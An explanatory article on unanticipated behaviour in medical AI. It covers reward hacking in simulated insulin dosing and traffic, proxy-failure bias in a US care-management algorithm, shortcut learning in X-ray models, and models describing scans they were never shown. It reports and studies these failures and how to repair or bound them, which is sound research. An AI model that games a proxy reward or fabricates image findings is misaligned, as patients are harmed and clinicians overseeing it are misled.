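# Autonomous AI behaviour that designers do not anticipate, and the risk of harm to patients

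## What is unanticipated AI behaviour, and how can it reach a patient?

Unanticipated behaviour in medical AI is behaviour that a system's designers did not foresee, whether or not they could have. It can arise in software that reads scans or recommends drug doses, and in newer systems that carry out clinical tasks such as renewing a prescription. It matters for safety because people tend to check for the failures they have thought of, so their checks can miss it.

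Insulin dosing is a simple example. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and without it their blood sugar climbs to dangerous levels. Suppose a team builds a program to choose the doses and scores it on how little the treatment costs. The program learns to give too little insulin because that lowers the cost, even though nobody asked for under-treatment. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a system of this kind on simulated patients. The patients did worse than they did under the dosing policy the researchers used for comparison.

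The program learned by reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the highest total. What comes out of the training is a policy: a rule that gives, for every situation the system might meet, the action to take or the odds of taking each of several actions. Here the situation is the patient's current state and the action is a dose. Laidlaw and colleagues give a formula for the quantity that training tries to raise. Written out term by term, it is

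$$J(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\times \text{average of}\,\left(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_0$, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps while the system follows that policy, the average runs over the different ways events could turn out, and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula has no term for what the designers meant. If the rewards count only money, then money is all that the training improves.

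In that literature an "agent" is whatever takes the actions. Clinical writers now mostly use the word more narrowly, for a system built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots) that plans steps, uses tools such as a records search, and acts on the results. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task, hands it to a person or stops. The steps an agent takes, as well as its final answer, can therefore be ones its designers did not anticipate.

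### Three meanings of "unanticipated"

Whether the insulin problem was unanticipated depends on whose expectations are meant. Often the word means only that the people who built a particular system did not foresee what it would do. In that sense, how much behaviour is unanticipated depends partly on the team, and a careless team will have more such surprises than a careful one.

A much stronger claim is that no reasonable designer could have foreseen the behaviour. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, retells a philosopher's example of unforeseeable harm, in which someone opens a door and breaks a vase behind it. People do not normally expect vases behind doors, and more ordinary care would not have prevented the accident.

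Designers also know some kinds of failure well but cannot predict individual cases. Giubilini discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver knew, as every driver does, that children run into roads, but he could not have known that this child would do so at that moment. Giubilini tells both stories to make a point about responsibility, but they also show the difference between the kinds of surprise.

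The insulin program is much closer to the lorry than to the vase. Its failure is an instance of reward hacking, in which a system pursues a stand-in for the real goal so successfully that it serves the real goal worse than before. Laidlaw and colleagues call this common and cite a catalogue of examples from 2018. A developer who scores a dosing system on cost today may be surprised by the result, but cannot reasonably claim that it was unknowable. The first team to meet a new failure may have had no way to expect it, but once it is published, later teams can read about it. Courts consider a related question, called foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the designer's, hospital's or clinician's place could have expected this kind of harm.

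Some people expect unanticipated behaviour to be common. Giubilini sets out an argument by the philosopher Andreas Matthias that nobody has enough control over a machine that can change its own rules while it is running. The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning in use, and weaker for a system whose developer fixes the policy before release, because the developer can at least test the policy that will be used with patients.

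### Errors, misuse, attacks and good surprises

Designers anticipate some failures. One of Matthias's own examples is an automatic test for lung cancer that its makers have tuned to miss few cancers, which means it raises more false alarms. A false alarm may cause a healthy person worry, expense and needless treatment. But it is an ordinary error, because the makers expected some number of false alarms and accepted them. The behaviour would be unanticipated if the false alarms clustered in one group of patients for a reason nobody had considered.

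In misuse, a person uses the system for something its makers did not intend. Doctronic, a company whose AI handles prescription renewals in Utah under a state programme that waives certain rules, has to guard against patients who open several accounts to collect several refills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) with the company therefore makes an identity check one of the first steps. In an attack, somebody deliberately tries to make the system fail. The office's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that outside testers acting as attackers found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

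Attacks and unanticipated behaviour partly overlap, because an attacker often succeeds by finding behaviour that the designers did not know about. In the ordinary clinical case, the behaviour appears while the clinician and the patient are using the system properly, without anyone looking for it.

A strategy that nobody expected may be a good one. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained systems with a penalty for straying too far from an existing policy, the systems did better than that policy on the real goal in every setting tested, including blood sugar control. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study of 500 urgent-care video or phone consultations, co-written by the company's chief executive. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and expert reviewers judged the AI better in 36.1% of the cases where the two differed. That figure is the company's own, and in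 nearly two thirds of the disagreements the AI was not judged better. Still, a reviewer who rejected every departure from usual practice would reject some improvements along with the mistakes, so the reviewer has to judge whether each departure is an improvement as well as notice it.

### Freedom to decide and freedom to act

People use "autonomous" both for systems that can act without approval and for systems that can produce a wide range of outputs. A conventional insulin pump can deliver doses without asking anyone, but it follows fairly simple predefined rules, as Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023) point out in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, so it is unlikely to do anything unexpected. A language model that drafts advice for a doctor can produce almost anything, but its output doesn't affect the patient until the doctor acts on it. *A six-level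 clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* makes the same distinction, noting that a very capable system may hold little authority if a clinician must approve what it does. Unanticipated behaviour can reach a patient directly when a system has both a wide range of possible outputs and the authority to act on them without approval.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in November, offer a scale for the authority to act. It has five levels, and it grades a particular task and action within a particular workflow, so one product can sit at different levels for different jobs. Insulin dosing could in principle sit at any of them:

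| Level | Name | Insulin dosing at that level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system shows the patient's glucose readings beside the dosing guideline. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The system recommends a dose, and a clinician who agrees writes the order. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The system prepares the order, and a clinician must approve it for this patient before it goes out. |
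| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system changes the dose by itself, within limits that the hospital set beforehand. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system runs the patient's insulin treatment for months and revises its own plan as readings come in. |

The same cost-saving policy would be a nuisance at A1 and an emergency at A4.

Two of the steps on this scale matter more than the others. One is the step from A1 to A2, which crosses what Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary. Below the boundary, a clinician has to turn advice into an order, and has several chances to notice that something looks wrong while choosing the drug and typing the dose. Above it, the order already exists, and approving it may take one click. Liu and Liu therefore ask for explicit, informed authorisation of each case before release.

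The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the system may act without anyone approving the particular case at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, draws the same line between drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order.

A software setting can determine how much is delegated to an AI tool. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for leaders of academic medical centres, describes inbox tools that draft replies to patients and, in some configurations, send them. It also warns that failures in systems that act happen faster and are harder to trace than a clinician's misreading of a recommendation.

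### Where existing systems sit

Most clinical AI works under human supervision. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes the usual arrangement as purely supportive, with clinicians making every decision, and argues for full autonomy only in some cases. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* found that humans still substantially supervise agents in clinical use. The evidence on agents is also limited. Ardic (2026) reports in *Clinical AI agents* that it comes largely from technical validation, prototypes and conceptual work, with relatively little from routine care.

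There are exceptions, some of them several years old. Saenz and colleagues cite LumineticsCore, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and ChestLink, which has European approval to write reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. For reading images, both fit A3 best, since no specialist has to approve the individual result. Treatment is a separate task and can stay with a clinician. If ChestLink reports an abnormal X-ray as normal, the danger is that the patient goes untreated.

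Utah's prescription renewal pilot is a useful example because it is designed to cross the delegation boundary, from A2 to A3, on a schedule. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreement, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, which is A2. For the next 1,000 patients, the physician reviews every decision afterwards, and after that physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Both of these stages are A3. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the thresholds apply to each group of medicines separately, which would make the supervised stage much longer. The pilot started in January 2026. According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), in July doctors were still reviewing every order and the company expected to move to full automation soon.

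A4 remains largely hypothetical. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), which uses its own three-level scale, found no medical agent that manages a clinical workflow from end to end with minimal oversight. Not everyone wants to reach A4. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, proposes an agent that prepares low-risk work for a clinician to review, and Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given task.

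### From output to harm

An output on a screen does not harm a patient by itself. Three parties stand between the output and the patient: the developer, who builds the system; the deployer, the organisation that puts it into care; and the clinician, who treats the patient. In a hospital these are usually separate parties, and they do not always agree on who is in charge. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the head of the Coalition for Health AI describing a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control agents. In Utah, Doctronic is both developer and deployer, and the reviewing physicians are its employees or contractors.

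A hypothetical patient there wants to renew her prescription for levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Her needs have changed since her last visit, and the old dose is now too high. The developer had the first opportunity to prevent a renewal at that dose, by leaving the drug off the list or requiring a recent blood result. The state office could have insisted on either before it approved the pilot.

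She proves her identity and photographs the bottle. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription with a different dose and finds none. If it had found one, it would have sent her case to a physician. It then asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and whether she has had the appropriate blood tests. She feels fine and says so. Nonalgorithmic notes that safe use of levothyroxine requires blood tests, and reports that researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* warned that public materials do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. Nothing in her answers triggers a rule, and the system approves the renewal.

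During the first phase, a physician can refuse the renewal. After that phase, the pharmacist is the first professional to handle it, and sees a label marking it as AI-generated and may refer it to a Doctronic physician. The patient can ask for a human doctor at any point, but she has no particular reason to. Once she is taking the tablets, her case may come up in a monthly review of 5–10% of cases. If reviewers choose those cases at random, they will miss hers at least nine times in ten, and a patient with a 30-day supply may have finished it before they look.

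How much harm an unanticipated action does depends on whether anyone can still correct it. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, an article on AI that controls physical equipment, Liu and Liu (2026) ask whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences stay within bounds. These questions also apply well to drugs. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must authorise an action from whether anyone can undo it, so approval does not settle them. Too much thyroid hormone usually does its damage slowly and shows up on an ordinary blood test, so a patient's own doctor, if she still has one, may well catch the mistake at the next visit. Too little insulin in type 1 diabetes can become an emergency within a day or so, which makes a monthly review useless. A person or an alarm has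 to monitor that patient's glucose readings while the system is choosing the doses.

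## Why does a system trained on a stand-in goal find strategies nobody intended?

An insulin program that under-treats patients to save money is doing what its training rewarded. To train it, the designers had to turn "treat this patient well" into a number that a computer could calculate after every dose. This number is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which would capture everything the designers want.

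### Why designers settle for a proxy

A true reward for diabetes care would have to include fainting and seizures from low blood sugar, eye and kidney damage from decades of high blood sugar, the inconvenience of treatment, and probably its price. This damage appears years too late to serve as feedback on a dose. The other items show up sooner, but the designer still has to decide how to weigh them against each other, and there is no agreed way to do so. A policy for treating sepsis raises the same difficulty, because a survivor's condition is much harder to record than survival itself.

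Some developers instead let a computer learn the reward from people's demonstrations of good behaviour or their choices between pairs of outcomes. The learned reward is still a proxy. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it can fit its training data and still score unwanted behaviour highly. For example, a reward learned from demonstrations of walking might also favour a robot that holds an odd pose without moving.

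Asking a language model to write the reward doesn't solve the problem either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tried this on three simulated tasks, one of them insulin dosing. Even with an extremely detailed description of the goal, the model often wrote a reward no closer to that goal than the one it wrote with no description.

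### Why a sensible proxy stops working

Proxies usually look reasonable when designers choose them. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The designers want short journeys and use the average speed of all vehicles as the proxy. This works with ordinary drivers, because journeys are shorter when traffic moves faster. But a self-driving car trained only to raise the average speed learned to stop on the slip road and stay there. The cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down for merging traffic, so the average speed rose, while everyone behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.

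Human drivers almost never park on a slip road, so ordinary traffic data would not have shown the designers that speed could rise in this way without journeys getting shorter. Training searches for whatever scores highest on the proxy. Some high-scoring behaviour is good, and some scores highly only because the proxy mismeasures it, but training rewards both according to the score alone. A wider search is therefore more likely to find behaviour that the designers did not foresee when they chose the proxy.

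Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this observation. It starts from a base policy, which is some existing way of behaving, such as typical human driving or a hospital's current dosing rule. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under the base policy:

$$\text{average under the base policy of}\;\left(\frac{\tilde R-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\times\frac{R-m}{\sigma}\right)=r,\qquad r>0$$

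Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward for an action in a given situation and $R$ is the true reward for the same action. Their averages under the base policy are $\tilde m$ and $m$, and their standard deviations, which measure how widely they vary, are $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$. The result $r$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient from statistics. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ trained on the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy:

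$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

where $J$ is the same discounted average of rewards that training tries to raise, calculated this time with the true reward.

The correlation requirement excludes cases where the proxy was never a reasonable measure. Without it, training a system to do the exact opposite of what its designers wanted would count as reward hacking, because the true reward would fall. The definition also requires the system to earn less true reward than the base policy, so a system that exploits a quirk in its proxy but still treats patients better than before is not reward hacking. This makes the choice of base policy important in medicine, because a system could exploit its proxy badly and still outperform a poor protocol.

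*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking differently, as any case where the proxy reward for an action far exceeds the true reward. An advantage of this definition is that it would flag a faulty dosing reward before any patient did worse. But it compares the sizes of the two rewards directly, which makes little sense when one is measured in dollars and the other in health risk. It would also flag errors that no policy ever encounters.

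### The insulin experiment

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, among other things. The simulator extends one that the US Food and Drug Administration approved. Each patient eats meals and wears a glucose sensor that gives slightly noisy readings. Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of readings and doses and chooses how much insulin to give.

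The true reward was a standard measure of health risk, with a minus sign so that scores closer to zero are better. The proxy rewarded cheap treatment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reuses the case and describes the proxy as the cost of insulin and hospital visits. The hospital visits probably explain why the proxy looked like a fair stand-in, because dangerous glucose levels raise costs as well as health risk. The two rewards correlated under the base policy.

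That base policy imitated a conventional feedback controller, which sets the dose from how far the glucose reading is from its target, how long it has been off, and how fast it is changing. The new policies started as copies of the base policy and then trained on the proxy. The scores below are in thousands, and each is the median of five training runs.

| How the policy was obtained | True reward |
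|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy without restraint | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with the best penalty for unusual doses | −73.4 |
| Trained on the proxy, with the best penalty for unusual combinations of glucose history and dose | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Unrestrained training made the health score about eight times worse than the base policy's. The five runs barely differed, so one unlucky run does not explain the result.

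The same proxy also produced a very good policy when training included a penalty for straying from the base policy, which researchers call regularisation. The best version of this penalty raised the score from −72.6 to −47.6, about 86% of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward. A developer who discarded the cost-based reward after seeing −599.0 would have removed the fault but also lost a lot of useful information.

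However, Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty by looking at the true reward. The score was −164.0 with a penalty one twentieth as strong, and −113.3 with one five times as strong, where the runs differed widely. Both scores are worse than the base policy's. A developer who cannot measure the true reward cannot tune the penalty this way, and would have to rely on theory or on some independent check of patients' health.

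### How small differences in dose add up

Penalising unusual doses did nothing for the patients, even though under-dosing was the problem, because glucose carries over from one decision to the next. Suppose a policy gives a hundredth of a unit less insulin than the base policy would, every five minutes. No clinician comparing two such doses would care. But there are 288 decisions in a day, so by the next morning the patient is nearly 3 units short and starts the day with higher glucose. The base policy would respond to the higher reading with more insulin, and the new policy does too, but it again gives slightly less than the base policy would.

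A penalty on doses compares the two policies' choices for the same patient at the same moment. If the patient's glucose is already dangerously high and both policies would now give similar doses, the penalty is small, even though the base policy would rarely have let the patient reach that point. The more successful penalty uses the occupancy measure, Laidlaw and colleagues' term for the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later time counting for less. That penalty is large when a patient spends days at glucose levels that are rare under the base policy, however ordinary each dose looks.

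Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the weakness is general. For any correlation between 0 and 1, and for a very broad family of penalties on individual choices, they construct a case in which the penalised score rises while the true reward falls. The construction includes a good state from which a policy can slip permanently into a bad one. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the probability of slipping at each step is 1% under the base policy and 2% under the altered policy. This small difference at each step raises the bad state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states from about half to about two thirds.

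The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer to a single question. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once developers train language models over long conversations or with tools.

### What a penalty can guarantee

The case for penalising occupancy rests on a theorem. It needs a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base policy, and uses the chi-squared divergence:

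$$\chi^2=\text{average under }\pi\text{ of}\left(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}}-1\right)$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are the two occupancy measures. If the policies behave identically, the divergence is 0. If it is 4, the situations and actions that make up the new policy's time are, on average, five times as common under it as under the base policy.

Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned. The theorem then states that

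$$\text{true gain}\;\geq\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the base policy. We then write the proxy score as $r$ times the true score plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$, so it is small when the proxy is strongly correlated with the true reward. A new policy can raise its proxy score by raising the true score or the remainder, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise in the average remainder to $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Subtracting that maximum from the proxy gain and dividing by $r$ gives the minimum improvement in the true score.

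If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2 standard deviations, $1-r^2$ is 0.36. With a divergence of 4, the square root of 0.36 × 4 is 1.2, so the true gain is at least (2 − 1.2) / 0.8 = 1.0 standard deviation. This is the best case, because no policy can gain 2 standard deviations on the proxy with a smaller divergence. The bound falls to zero at a divergence of about 11.1. With a divergence of 25, the square root of 0.36 × 25 is 3, and the bound is (2 − 3) / 0.8 = −1.25. The policy might still be an improvement, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

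Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a tighter bound:

$$\text{true gain}\;\geq\; r\times\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-(\text{proxy gain})^2}$$

For the same two cases it gives 1.6 and −1.15. It too reaches zero at about 11.1, so it indicates a larger improvement for a policy that stays close to the base policy but does not allow the policy to move any further away.

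Both guarantees apply only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation gives no information about the true reward for any other behaviour, which could be arbitrarily bad. If the existing protocol never withholds insulin for a whole day, its records contain no information about how accurately the proxy would score doing so. A developer also needs a value for the correlation, and calculating it requires the true reward. Having clinicians score a sample of ordinary cases could perhaps provide an estimate of the correlation, but it would be only as good as their scoring.

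Nobody can calculate the occupancy measures directly in a realistic simulation, so in each round of training, Laidlaw and colleagues run both policies and train a second network to tell their behaviour apart. If the network can do this easily, the new policy has strayed, and the method subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward before updating the policy.

Liu and colleagues also change the target. They train the policy against the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In five simulated settings, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. This caution is probably right for dosing, but the designer still has to assume the correlation.

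### Sudden shifts as systems grow

Laidlaw and colleagues took several of their test cases, including the insulin one, from an earlier study of how reward hacking depends on a system's capability. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies across four simulations, which covered traffic, pandemic response, an arcade game and glucose control. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others replaced one measure with another, or measured the right thing in only part of the system. For each proxy, they trained networks of increasing size, and the largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest.

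Five of the nine proxies led to misaligned policies, with the true reward falling as the networks grew. In four of those five, including the car parked on the slip road, the fall was sudden. With smaller networks, the car merged and slowed the other cars a little, but beyond a certain network size it stopped merging altogether. A team that tested only the smaller networks and extended the trend would have missed the sudden fall.

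Checking the proxy against the true reward would have given little warning, because the two were still positively correlated in most cases. Pan and colleagues also tried automatic detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector did poorly on at least one task.

The researchers designed all nine proxies to be flawed, so the five that failed don't show how often proxies fail in practice. The other four did no harm. In the arcade game, for example, a reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible still produced high scores, because a plane that survives longer earns points by passing checkpoints. The networks were also small by today's standards. Still, the results show that a more capable system can do worse with the same reward, and that this can happen without a gradual decline first.

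### Whose goal is the true one

In Pan and colleagues' glucose case, the proxy was a measure of health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who needed the cheapest treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin to do it. This was the only misaligned case without a sudden shift.

Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Lowering the risk of a visit by one percentage point saves an expected $13.50, which pays for about 42 units. They found the larger network's treatment more expensive overall, so it must have used more than 42 extra units for each percentage point of risk it removed.

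Most clinicians would be surprised to hear this policy called misaligned, since the patient was safer. But a patient who pays for her own insulin may ration it when the bill goes up, so cost can affect health too. Two groups of researchers used the same simulator, one with health as the true reward and cost as the stand-in, the other with the roles reversed, and both called the outcome reward hacking. The definition of reward hacking doesn't settle which group chose the right true reward. Somebody has to decide whose goal counts, and in a commercial product it will often be the developer or the hospital that buys it rather than the patient.

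### Cost as a stand-in for need

A widely used American algorithm relied on a proxy that failed in real care. Health systems use software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues reported that one such algorithm predicted each patient's future health-care costs and treated the prediction as a measure of need. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* reports that the algorithm reached more than 70 million people in the United States.

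Sicker patients usually cost more to treat, but costs also depend on whether people can get care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* explains that Black patients typically have lower costs because they are less likely to seek or receive care. It calls this error label bias, which means training a model to predict a biased stand-in for what matters. As a result, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports a calculation by Obermeyer and colleagues that replacing cost as the stand-in could have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

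Laidlaw and colleagues cite this study as a real-world harm of reward hacking, but it fits the term only loosely. The algorithm made predictions rather than discovering a strategy by trying out actions. Showing that it met the formal definition would also require comparing it with how health systems chose patients before they had it. The case is in one respect more worrying than the insulin case, because the proxy failed in ordinary use, without intense optimisation pushing the system into unusual situations. It failed for one group of patients, and the overall link between cost and illness hid that failure.

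*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validation would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity and cleared the model. An algorithm can pass a test of how well it predicts cost and still be unfit for choosing patients.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the findings come from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that Obermeyer and colleagues warned the findings may not apply elsewhere. The researchers also developed a corrected version of the algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. The repair was fairly simple in this case because, once somebody had noticed the problem, they could change what the algorithm predicted.

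### Repairing a faulty reward

Much of the later research aims to make such repairs routine. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching* edits only the last step of a learned reward model, which turns the model's internal description of a situation into a reward. The corrections can come from automatic monitors or human reviewers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* aims to weaken the effect of training wherever the reward is likely to be wrong.

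Both approaches depend on something noticing where the reward is wrong. A 2026 method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is meant to get the reward right before any policy runs, which would suit medicine, where trying out a bad policy on patients is unacceptable. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a short list of measurable features. The method then generates pairs of outcomes described by those features, asks which is better, and uses the answers to set each feature's weight.

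On the insulin task and the two others, this produced rewards closer to the true one than asking a language model to write the reward directly. The researchers measured closeness by checking whether the learned and true rewards ranked 500 simulated runs in the same order. Those runs came from policies being trained on the true reward, so the measure gives little evidence about behaviour that only a policy trained on the learned reward would find, and it could miss the slip-road problem.

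The 2025 paper from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describes a method for finding that behaviour and correcting the proxy. The method trains a policy on the faulty proxy, runs it alongside a reference policy, and collects judgements of which run in each pair is better. It then fits a correction to add to the proxy, trains a new policy on the corrected reward, and repeats. The correction is designed to leave the proxy unchanged where it already ranked a pair correctly, and to favour lowering the reward for the worse run where it did not, since overly high rewards cause most known cases of reward hacking.

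This worked well in simulation, even though the reference policy had learned from only a handful of expert demonstrations. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat it in all four settings, including insulin dosing. But no clinician judged the runs. The comparisons between runs were made using the true reward, because asking experts for so many would have cost too much. In the insulin case, each round used 1,521 comparisons, which would take a clinician about 25 hours at a minute each.

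The insulin reward also remained imperfect after the repair. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a policy on it for longer than they had during the repair process, the policy's performance eventually deteriorated. Performance did not deteriorate when they did the same with the repaired traffic and pandemic rewards. A developer who keeps training on a repaired dosing reward would therefore need to check the policy against patients' health again, even if the reward has not changed since the last check.

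## What do models learn from hospital records that nobody meant to teach?

Most medical AI learns from records of patients whom clinicians have treated. Those records show how patients fared under the care they received, but often omit why clinicians chose that care. A model trained on them can learn patterns that come from a hospital's habits and equipment, along with the signs of disease. Its designers may not notice, because these patterns also help the model give right answers on other records from the same hospital.

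### Why asthma looked protective

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death (Caruana et al., *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than other patients with pneumonia.

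This is confounding by indication, a misleading link in medical records that arises because doctors treat sicker patients differently. Invented numbers for 1,200 patients show how it comes about:

| | Ordinary ward | Intensive care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 90 of 900 died (10%) | 4 of 100 died (4%) | 94 of 1,000 died (9.4%) |
| With asthma | 4 of 20 died (20%) | 9 of 180 died (5%) | 13 of 200 died (6.5%) |

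Patients with asthma do worse than other patients both on the ward and in intensive care. They do better overall because nine in ten of them get intensive care, compared with one in ten of the others. A model given only the overall outcomes learns to treat asthma as protective.

The 6.5% prediction is correct for patients with asthma who keep getting the usual care, but it is misleading when a hospital uses it to decide who needs that care. If all 200 went to the ordinary ward and died at the rate for asthma patients there, 40 would die instead of 13. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because including asthma as an input would make its predictions for those records more accurate.

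The most accurate model in the original project was a neural network, which nobody could read in the same way. The researchers judged it too risky for patients and chose a simpler model. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that the network had learned similar patterns that no readable rule had exposed. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that was both readable and accurate. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with similar ones for chest pain and heart disease, and a clinician could then remove all of them.

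Confounding can also make a good treatment look harmful. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of severe sepsis, where the sickest patients may get fluids earlier than others and still do worse. An analyst can correct for severity only as far as the records capture it. No statistical test can confirm that they capture all of it, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether they do.

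### Shortcuts in medical images

A model that reads scans can make errors by relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. In a well-known demonstration published in 2018, Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two sources, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others.

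With pneumonia rates that far apart, a network can score well just by knowing which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues measured performance as the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking the images by hospital alone would have scored about 0.86. A network could identify the source of an image more than 99.9% of the time, probably helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner.

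The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. That drop could have other causes, since patients and scanners differ between hospitals. So Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When they made it ten times as common at one source as at the other, performance rose on images from those two sources but not on images from Indiana. This is much better evidence than the drop alone that the network was using the hospital as a cue.

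The same thing happened with COVID-19. Researchers in a hurry had often taken their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed that networks trained this way did very well on new images from the same collections and much worse on images from elsewhere. The networks relied on cues that included text at the edge of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. Training on more images from the same collections would not have helped, because those images would have contained the same cues.

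General-purpose models that take both text and images can also pick up cues from the wording of the question. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu and colleagues removed the images from medical exam questions and found that leading models still answered many of them correctly. Some beat chance even on questions chosen because they needed the image. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Asadi and colleagues found that models described findings in scans they had not been given. The models also scored lower when told that they had no image and should guess than when the image was left out without mention.

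The exams are partly at fault. A question that gives a patient's age, symptoms and travel history may have only one likely answer, and a good doctor would use those clues too. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests. But a high score on these exams is poor evidence that a model can read a scan. If an image fails to upload, the clinic needs an error message, because a confident report written without the image would look like any other.

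### The AI Clinician

Recommending treatment is harder for an AI system than predicting or diagnosing, because the records show only what followed the treatments that doctors chose. The best-known case is the AI Clinician, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis often makes blood pressure fall dangerously. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

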